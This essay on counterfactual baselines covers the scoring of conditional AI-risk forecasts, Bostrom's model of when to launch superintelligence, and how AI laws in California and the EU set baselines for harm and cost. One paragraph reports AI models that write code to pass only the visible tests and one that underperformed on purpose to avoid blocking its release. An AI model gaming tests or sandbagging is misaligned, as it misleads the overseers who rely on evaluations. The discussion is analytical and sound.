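Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 60% chance of failing this winter unless its owner repairs it, and a rival puts the chance at 5%. The owner repairs the dam, and it holds. Someone who ignores the word "unless" would score the engineer 0.36 and the rival 0.0025, and conclude that the engineer raised a false alarm.

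However, neither of them had made a forecast about a repaired dam, so their forecasts can't be scored. The fact that the repaired dam held doesn't help to show whether the engineer was right about the unrepaired one.

Other evidence might show whether the engineer's estimate was right. An inspector could examine the parts that the owner replaced. Or suppose the engineer had given the same warning about ten similar dams, and the owners had repaired only six. If each unrepaired dam had a 60% chance of failing during the winter, and the dams fail independently, the chance that all four would survive is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If all four did survive, the engineer was probably exaggerating. This test isn't quite fair, because the owners may have repaired the six dams in the worst condition.

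Ord's talk includes a real example from climate change. By 2024 the world was clearly not on the worst of the emissions paths that scientists had described. Ord partly credits people's response to the threat, so lower emissions don't show that those who warned about the worst path were wrong. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Nobody's actions had changed that quantity, so it would be fair to fault anyone who had confidently predicted 6°C, whatever happened to emissions.

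If advanced AI systems turn out to be safe, it will be harder to tell whether developers made them safe or they were never very dangerous. The best available check is to test the intermediate steps of an argument. Cotra's argument requires models that understand how people evaluate them and exploit that understanding. In the 2025 podcast, Ord describes models that write programs to pass only the tests they can see, and one that deliberately did badly on a test after learning that a high score would prevent its release. These cases support the early steps of her argument but don't establish the last one. Shah says that when he looks into such examples, they seldom resemble a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own.

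Anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can say that the warning worked, whether or not it did, so people who give warnings should state in advance what would count as heeding them. Cotra's three assumptions do this reasonably well. If companies race ahead with only basic precautions, the kind of training she describes produces world-changing AI, and no takeover follows, that will be evidence against her argument. Although nobody would survive to confirm their prediction, Yudkowsky and Soares take a greater risk of being proved wrong, because a single superintelligence built with present methods that left people alive would refute them.

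An all-things-considered estimate such as Ord's does not depend on a condition that might not be met, but a single safe century would barely test it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% gives a safe century a 90% chance, and someone who puts it at 1% gives a safe century a 99% chance, so a safe century would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests checking Ord's forecasts of more frequent events instead, and hoping that his accuracy there carries over.

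## Whether to delay superintelligence

Whether to build superintelligence depends on both the chance of catastrophe and what happens if nobody builds it. Writers who compare the gamble to Russian roulette assume a player who can decline and walk away unharmed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) instead compares it to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will otherwise die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom's baseline is a world without superintelligence, in which everyone now alive will go on ageing and die.

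The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live later. Bostrom, a philosopher whose best-known work takes the impersonal view, leaves that view for a future paper.

### The break-even risk

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L the average number of years people would live after a success, and B the number they have left without it. Launching raises life expectancy if

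(1 − p) · L > B, or p < 1 − B/L

Bostrom sets B at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). For L, he assumes that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

| Assumption | B | L | Break-even p |
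|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's baseline | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Ordinary medicine doubles the years people have left | 80 | 1,400 | 94% |
| Ordinary medicine almost defeats ageing | 700 | 1,400 | 50% |
| Other catastrophes threaten the waiting world | 29 | 1,400 | 98% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 18 | 33 | 44% |

The fourth row adds a 1% yearly chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, kills everyone. An average of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. The added risk raises the total to 3.5%, and the average falls to 29 years. The row assumes that superintelligence would remove the extra danger.

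Plausible changes to the baseline barely change the 97% figure, because 40 and 80 years are both very short compared with 1,400. The result depends much more on how long people would live after a success and how much they value the distant years. At a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom treats as medium, 1,400 years are worth only as much as 33 undiscounted years.

### Waiting for safer AI

Few people would choose between today and never if they could choose next decade. In Bostrom's fuller model, people face a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk from p₀ to p(t) = p₀e^(−rt) by year t. Life expectancy with a launch in year t is

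E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) peaks when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 50% risk of failure, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of success by about 5 points. A person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but they miss out on a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years, the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The gain and loss from waiting another year are then both about 2 points, so it is time to launch.

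In the model, the best delay is short when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If research removed only 1% of the risk each year, a year's delay would gain half a point and lose 1.25, so it would be best to launch at once, with a 50% risk of killing everyone. If research removed 90% each year, the best delay would be 1.7 years, because little risk would remain after that.

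The baseline matters far more here than in the simplest model. The next table applies the formula to different death rates during the wait, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year.

| World during the wait | Yearly death rate | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's baseline | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
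| Ordinary medicine halves the death rate | 1.25% | 10.0% | 6.6 years | 15 years |
| Ordinary medicine cuts it by 90% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 24 years | 32 years |
| Other catastrophes add 1 point | 3.5% | 24.4% | None | 6.8 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | 0.75% | 6.0% | 11 years | 20 years |

The last row points to a weakness in the model. A constant death rate of 2.5% would kill about 200 million people in the first year. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The average person does have roughly 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period, and the model makes many of them happen earlier. It therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is, so the eight-month figure is much too short. The 11-year and 20-year figures are somewhat too long, because the death rate among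 people now alive would rise as they aged.

The best date also differs from person to person. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should hurry.

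### When to pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its help. In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half, and the following five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pause is often about 16 months, taken after the system exists, so he advises building the system quickly and then delaying its launch.

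On these assumptions, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone it by 37 days. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a four-month delay would lower a 50% risk to 48%. In Bostrom's fast phase, the same delay would lower it to about 34%.

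A pause might also last much longer than anyone intended. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that AI progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause now would probably become an AI winter. Bostrom lists further dangers, including secret military programmes, an oppressive enforcement system, and a stockpile of faster chips that makes progress explosive once the pause ends.

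His model can show how likely a permanent halt must be to outweigh the benefits of waiting. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years gives about 910. If the pause becomes permanent, life expectancy is 40 years. Waiting is therefore better unless the chance of a permanent pause exceeds about 24%. That is a fairly demanding condition for opponents of a pause, but nobody has good evidence on whether the chance is that high.

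### Counting future generations

Extinction would deprive people now alive of their remaining years and prevent all later generations. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* modeled a modest concern for those generations by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this assumption raises the best delay from 8 months to 11 years.

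| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person now alive sees a successful launch | 80% | 71% |
| Chance that humanity survives the launch | 81% | 94% |

The longer wait is worse for people now alive, because about a quarter of them would die during it at Bostrom's death rate. It is much better for humanity, because new people are born and ordinary deaths don't end the species.

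If only humanity's survival counts, the harm from waiting another year is the chance of some other existential catastrophe in that year. Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 for all causes this century and 1 in 10 for AI leave about 7% for everything else, or a little under 0.1% a year. Using 0.1% in place of the individual death rate, the timing formula gives a launch after 29 years in this example, when the risk from AI has fallen to 0.9%. With a background risk of 1% a year, it gives a launch after 8 years, when the risk from AI is 8.7%.

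McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is dangerous relative to other sources of that risk, and to increase it otherwise. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he adds that selfish actors should accept even more risk.

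Bostrom made the classic case for putting safety before speed in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Advanced technology could one day support enormous numbers of people across many galaxies, so every year of delay forgoes a vast number of happy lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a small rise in the chance of extinction can matter more than a long delay. If the good future would last a billion years, a 1-percentage-point rise in that chance loses as much in expectation as a delay of 10 million years. A delay of a few decades loses far less. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom argued that it was crucial to give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations, since it might become unstoppable.

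The 2003 and 2026 papers don't contradict each other, because they count different people. The argument in "Astronomical Waste" also depends on the world being reasonably safe while it waits. Leopold Aschenbrenner questioned this in 2020, arguing that humanity may be rich enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. In that case, faster growth could improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised the danger in the short term.

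### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ. Society can switch AI off at any time, after which consumption stays level and the risk disappears. His baseline is thus a comfortable world that stops getting richer, whereas Bostrom's is one in which everybody dies. Society should keep AI running until

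u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/δ

Here u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. The left side is therefore the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because each year of life is worth more to them and extra money is worth less.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. Society should then stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start, how long AI should run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

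| Value of extra consumption | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to consumption (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Falls with the square of consumption | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |

Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so the tolerable risk is uncertain in the model if AI only makes people richer. It rises greatly if AI also lowers death rates, because extra wealth matters less as people get richer, while an extra decade of healthy life keeps most of its value. The benefit from AI and the loss from extinction are then both measured in years of life, and Jones's model comes much closer to Bostrom's. Tom Houlden has extended the model to let ordinary growth continue without AI and to let a pause improve safety. With ordinary growth, people give up less by switching AI off, because the world without it also gets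 richer.

### Status quo bias and the reversal test

People often prefer an arrangement simply because it is already in place. In a 1989 experiment, Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each student a swap. About nine in ten in both groups kept what they had, although chance had decided who got what.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). The test is to ask someone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they must explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. If they can't, they may be favouring it because it is familiar. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people object to raising but would be horrified to see fall. People can have good reasons to oppose a change in either direction, such as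 the disruption and risks it would bring.

Someone who opposes a five-year delay can ask themselves whether they would welcome superintelligence five years sooner. If not, they must believe the present pace of AI is about right, even though it results from chip supplies, investors' moods and rivalry between companies, and nobody chose it by weighing deaths from ageing against the risk of extinction. Bostrom passes this test, because in many of his scenarios the best policy is to reach the capability sooner than expected and then pause. Supporters of a pause also pass if they think faster progress would be worse.

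A harder version reverses the whole bargain. Suppose someone would not accept a 20% risk of extinction in exchange for a 1,400-year life. Now suppose people already expected to live 1,400 years but faced a single 20% risk of extinction, which they could avoid only by agreeing to age and die within about 40 years. If the same person would also refuse to give up the long life to avoid the risk, they probably accept ageing because it is normal. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would avoid the risk in both cases, and shows no bias.

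Supporters of a fast launch can apply the same test. Suppose governments had banned advanced AI in 2015, and someone now proposed lifting the ban at a 20% risk of killing everyone. A person who would keep that ban but opposes imposing one today has to explain the difference. They may be able to, because a new ban would create problems that a long-established one has already been through, such as the enforcement and secret programmes Bostrom describes. Supporters of a pause can point out that governments can end a delay whenever they like but nobody can undo a failed launch, although deaths during the delay are also permanent.

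### Replies to the paper

Most critics accepted the arithmetic and attacked what it leaves out. (One did find a mistake. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the published table gives a delay of 14.3 years where the formula gives 31.4.)

Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He thought the surgery analogy left the patient's wishes out of the decision. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that concern for parents favours speed, just as concern for children favours delay.

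Another participant, habryka, pointed out that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. That is true, but habryka's reply is stronger: the model assumes indifference to extinction, and a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction.

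Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the share of people expected to die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it is better for future generations because some people survive to have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same.

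Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that a heart patient can consent to the operation, but most of the people a launch might kill would have no say. He considers the support of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum, but doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom defended his model on LessWrong by arguing that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This answers the objection to the model, but a favourable result still wouldn't entitle a company to launch.

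Several commenters wanted the comparison to include better alternatives, such as research on ageing, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and work to raise human intelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would justify a longer wait. His paper shows how the best date changes if death rates fall sharply, but one critic complained that it never estimates the chance of this. The second table above shows how much that estimate matters. Others noted that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. They also noted that it assumes everybody would get the new medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires got it and lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

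Kulveit also predicted that people would repeat the conclusion without its conditions. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarized the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

Commenters also disagreed about whether a pause would harm the people who died during it. One called a delayed cure a forgone benefit, like the golf clubs that Batman keeps for himself. A defender of faster development compared a government that halts AI research to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The surgeon's patient would have lived if nobody had interfered. The comparison holds for AI only if companies, left alone, would have produced the cure before the patient died and without killing everyone first. The two sides disagree about how likely that is.

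## AI laws and their cost-benefit analyses

Legislators also have to assume something about what companies would do without a law. Some write a baseline into the law by counting a harm only if an AI model adds to what people could already do. Government economists use another baseline when they estimate a law's cost, because they count only what the law changes.

### Information people could find elsewhere

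California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025). *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, calls it a "weaker sequel". SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

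SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude information that people could get elsewhere, but they define the other sources differently. SB 1047 excluded harm from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model, which was roughly a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. SB 53 excludes information available "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", where a foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size.

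Suppose someone uses a frontier model to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. The crucial instructions are not on any website, but a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop would also have supplied them. The small model is not a covered model, so under SB 1047 the information would have been considered available elsewhere and the deaths would not have been a critical harm. However, the small model is a foundation model, which is not an alternative source under SB 53, so the incident would count under that law.

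| Where else the instructions were available | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary website, in similar form | Left out | Left out |
| A small AI model that anyone can download | Left out | Counts |
| A rival's frontier model, and nowhere else | Counts | Counts |
| Scattered across public papers that nobody had put together | Arguably left out | Probably counts |

SB 53 uses something close to a pre-AI baseline for information. SB 1047 used a partly post-AI baseline, which would have risen as small models improved. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, argues that this would have made it hard to hold a developer liable. According to the post, uncovered models could already make nearly all existing information accessible to ordinary people, so a covered model would almost have had to do original intellectual work before its help counted. This may be overstated, since a small model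 can get a crucial step wrong, but such gaps would have narrowed every year.

SB 53 has the opposite drawback, since it makes developers treat help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk even if anyone can download equally good help. This matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess and disclose such risks and doesn't make them liable for resulting deaths.

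These exclusions apply only to information. If an AI agent carries out a destructive cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, its developer can't claim an exclusion on the grounds that a human hacker could have done the same.

### Reference models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has a moving baseline in one of its central definitions. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which is a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", and it defines those as capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models. As the frontier advances, a model could in principle leave this class without becoming any less dangerous. (The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in the class, which makes leaving harder.)

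Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter, as the European Commission explains, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter reduces outside scrutiny for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". To qualify, a new model has to meet three conditions:

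- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- It has no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. The developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety documents either, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It must still explain to the EU's AI Office why the comparison holds.

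This resembles the competitor clauses in company safety frameworks, but a careless rival can't lower the standard as easily. A reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to assess it fully, which includes having its weights. A company always meets this condition for its own models but almost never for a rival's closed model. The assessment requirement is weaker for models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, which can serve as references without a full assessment if there are no reasonable grounds for thinking their risks unacceptable.

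The Code's security rules do compare a model directly with other companies' products. A developer doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. As Google DeepMind also reasons, a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the exemption applies even if the open model is unsafe or illegal to release. If Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, the exemption now covers models that would have needed strong protection in the spring.

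The wording leaves some doubt about whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker than an open one overall but better at biology. Exempting such a model would defeat the purpose, because a thief would gain something dangerous. Williams and colleagues also find it unclear whether developers may use competitors as a baseline for safety measures, such as filters on dangerous requests. The Code's section on those measures has no similar exemption.

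### Comparing a rule with the world without it

In Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of their regulations. The usual baseline is "no action", a forecast of the world without the proposed rule rather than a description of current conditions. According to a comparison by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), agencies should consider in this forecast how the market would evolve, which other regulations would change, and how well companies comply with existing ones.

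OMB issued the original circular in 2003 and replaced it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, as the Center reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). In February 2025, under a new president, OMB withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text, so the 2023 version governed those final rules for only a few weeks. Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, had criticised the revision as an attempt to steer results towards the previous administration's preferences. Her objections included its treatment of discounting and of whether regulation is justified at all.

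The two versions give mostly the same advice on baselines. The 2003 text advises an agency to measure costs and benefits against several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice would significantly affect the result. It also says that when a rule largely repeats what a law passed by Congress already requires, the agency should use the world before that law as its baseline. The agency may add a comparison with the law in place to isolate the effects of its own choices.

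Whittington's *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis* illustrates these choices with a pollution limit that a regulator later tightens. The same arithmetic works for AI. In an invented example, AI agents leak confidential data 100 times a year, and forecasters expect 120 to 160 leaks next year if nothing changes. Congress passes a law that would hold leaks at 100, and an agency proposes further testing that would reduce them to 80. Each leak costs $1 million. Complying with the law costs $35 million, and the testing costs another $15 million.

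| Leaks forecast with no law or rule | Leaks avoided by both | Net benefit of both | Leaks avoided by the testing alone | Net benefit of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | −$10 million | 20 | +$5 million |
| 140 | 60 | +$10 million | 20 | +$5 million |
| 160 | 80 | +$30 million | 20 | +$5 million |

An opponent who picked the lowest forecast could truthfully report that the whole package loses money, and the agency could just as truthfully reply that its own part is worth having under every forecast. Whittington warns that analysts may choose a baseline to get the answer they want, and argues that using several should be standard practice because it exposes the assumption. He adds that agencies should use the same forecasts of basic matters such as economic growth and technological change, as they already use the same rules on discounting. Otherwise, two agencies could assess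 AI rules using quite different forecasts.

He also finds three meanings in the phrase "costs of inaction". It can mean the benefit of a policy, the deterioration from today to a future state, or a description of that future state. In the middle row of the example, these would be 60 avoided leaks, 40 more leaks than this year, and 140 leaks in total.

Circular A-4 binds federal agencies but not Congress or state legislatures. Anyone who argues about an AI law's burden still has to make the same choices.

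### Existing duties and voluntary practice

Opponents of SB 1047 described its duty of reasonable care as a heavy new burden. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that American tort law, which lets people sue over carelessness that harms them, already imposed that duty on AI developers. On this view, the bill mostly clarified an existing obligation, though it did add requirements for annual audits, published safety plans, and the ability to shut models down.

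The reply is right about the law on paper, but an analyst following Circular A-4 would also ask how far developers complied with it. If no one had ever successfully sued a developer over a catastrophe, and developers didn't expect anyone to, a duty that the attorney general could enforce might change their behaviour considerably. The bill's costs and benefits would then both be larger than Brookings suggests.

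The estimated effect of SB 53 similarly depends on what developers would do voluntarily. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Suppose that publishing a framework costs $1 million a year and that eight of ten developers already do so. If all eight would continue without the law, it changes the behaviour of two developers and costs $2 million a year. If four of the eight would otherwise have stopped, the law changes the behaviour of six and costs $6 million a year, but it also adds three times as much disclosure.

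In assessing SB 53, what developers would have done without the law matters more than what they were doing on the day it passed. Voluntary promises can weaken, as Anthropic's did when it removed its commitment to pause. SB 53 requires continued disclosure, but it wouldn't have prevented that removal, because a developer may loosen its safeguards as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

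### The disputed cost of the AI Act

Before proposing a major law, the European Commission compares its options with a "baseline scenario", a forecast of how the problem would develop if the EU kept its present policies. The forecast accounts for laws already in force and any changes expected from member states. For the AI Act, the baseline included existing law on product safety, data protection and discrimination, and the likelihood that some countries would start to regulate AI separately.

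Including national laws in the baseline can turn the Act's cost to developers into a saving. Suppose meeting the Act's requirements costs a developer €7,000 per system, and that without the Act, five countries would each have introduced requirements costing €3,000 per system. The Act adds €7,000 per system compared with a Europe without AI laws. If the baseline includes the five national laws, a developer that sells in all five countries saves €8,000 per system, while one that sells in only one of them still pays €4,000 more.

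In its April 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission assumed that an average high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, costs about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking that the system met them would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Companies that used the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

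A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had estimated a much higher cost of €29,277 per system, about 17% of the development cost, assuming the developer had previously done none of the required work. The Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 is about 4%. Part of the gap is human oversight, which the Commission counted separately as a cost to users. Much of the rest is work that the Commission expected developers to do anyway. For instance, a company selling software that detects tumours has to test its accuracy whether or not a law requires it, because hospitals wouldn't buy the software otherwise.

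In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Three CEPS researchers replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the report had misused their study. They said the study's 17% estimate for compliance costs was a maximum and applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems.

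A 17% overhead costs €31 billion if it applies to about €182 billion of spending. The table shows how changing the two disputed assumptions affects that cost when spending stays the same.

| Share of AI spending that is high-risk | Developers start from nothing (17%) | Developers already do most of the work (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €1.6 billion | €0.4 billion |
| 15% | €4.7 billion | €1.1 billion |
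| 58% | €18 billion | €4.2 billion |
| 100% | €31 billion | €7.3 billion |

The largest figure is about 85 times the smallest. CEPS was right that the bottom row doesn't describe the Act, since the Commission had considered regulating all AI systems and rejected that option. But the Commission's own range may have been too low. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, assessed 106 systems used in business. It found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were too unclear to classify. If all the unclear cases were high-risk, the share would be 58%.

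The two sides also disagreed about the cost to small companies. The Center for Data Innovation warned that a small company could pay up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that setting up a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The top of that range plus one year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000. European law already requires makers of medical devices to have such a system, so they would pay only to adapt it. A start-up selling recruitment software might have no such system and have to pay most of the full cost, so an average of the two would not be accurate for either company.

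If spending on AI doubles, every figure in the table doubles, but the cost per system stays the same. The harm the law could prevent probably grows too, so a higher forecast doesn't by itself make the law better or worse value. The 2021 baseline also didn't account for a change in the kind of AI people use. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the proposed Act. The impact assessment therefore didn't estimate the cost of the duties that the Code of Practice covers.

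### California's automated decisions

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules for businesses that use automated systems to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. It estimated that the rules would cost businesses $834 million in the first year. The draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the draft to software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement. The estimate fell to $143 million, and the agency expected that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer be subject to the rules.

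The revision saved businesses $691 million compared with the earlier draft, but still cost them $143 million compared with having no rules. A politician could cite the first figure to claim that the agency had helped business, or the second to claim that it had burdened business. Most of the saving came from changing the rules rather than from correcting the estimate of what firms would have done anyway.

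The remaining estimate does depend on a forecast, because businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. If the number of users grew by 25% a year after an analyst counted them in early 2025, it would be 56% higher two years later, and a $143 million cost would become about $223 million. Existing law also changed in October 2025, when separate California regulations began requiring employers to keep records from automated hiring systems for four years. Employers already keeping these records would spend less to meet some of the privacy agency's requirements, so an estimate made before October could be too high for employers even if it was too low overall.

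Growth assumptions had a much larger effect on the benefits. The original package also required cybersecurity audits, and the agency estimated in its economic assessment that the package would reduce losses from cybercrime by $1.5 billion in 2027 and $66.3 billion in 2036. That is a 44-fold increase, or about 52% a year for nine years. If the benefit grew by 20% a year instead, it would reach only $7.7 billion in 2036. An increase as large as the agency expected is possible, especially if AI makes attacks cheaper, but it depends far more on how much crime there would be without the rules than on the rules themselves.

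### Catastrophes without an agreed probability

An analyst can estimate the cost of an audit, but forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by large factors. Analysts therefore often state the costs in money and describe the benefits in words, as the Commission largely did for the AI Act. Readers can then easily treat the benefits as zero, because the only total given is for costs.

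Circular A-4 offers a better method, called break-even or threshold analysis. The analyst asks how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the rule. For a catastrophe, the required fall in its yearly probability is

Δp = C / (N · V)

where C is the yearly cost of the rule, N the number of deaths, and V the amount that people would collectively pay to prevent one death. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and might prevent a catastrophe that would kill a million people, with V at $10 million. The loss is then $10 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 20,000.

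That threshold doesn't depend on the baseline risk, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on it. But they need the baseline to judge whether the rule could plausibly meet it.

| Yearly risk without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | More than all of it |

A modest reporting requirement might well remove 0.5% of a risk, but few people would expect it to remove half. Whether a rule is worth its cost also depends on what companies would do voluntarily. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 with no precautions, a rule might have to remove 5% of it to justify its cost. But if companies would remove 80% of the risk anyway, only 1 in 5,000 remains, and the same rule would have to remove 25% of that.

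Break-even analysis can make almost any rule look worthwhile if the imagined catastrophe is large enough. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people instead of a million, the rule needs to reduce its probability by only 1 in 20 million a year, which is too little for anyone to detect. The analyst should also count any risk the rule adds, for example by moving development to a country with weaker safeguards. An added risk of 1 in 20 million a year would cancel the benefit and be just as hard to detect.

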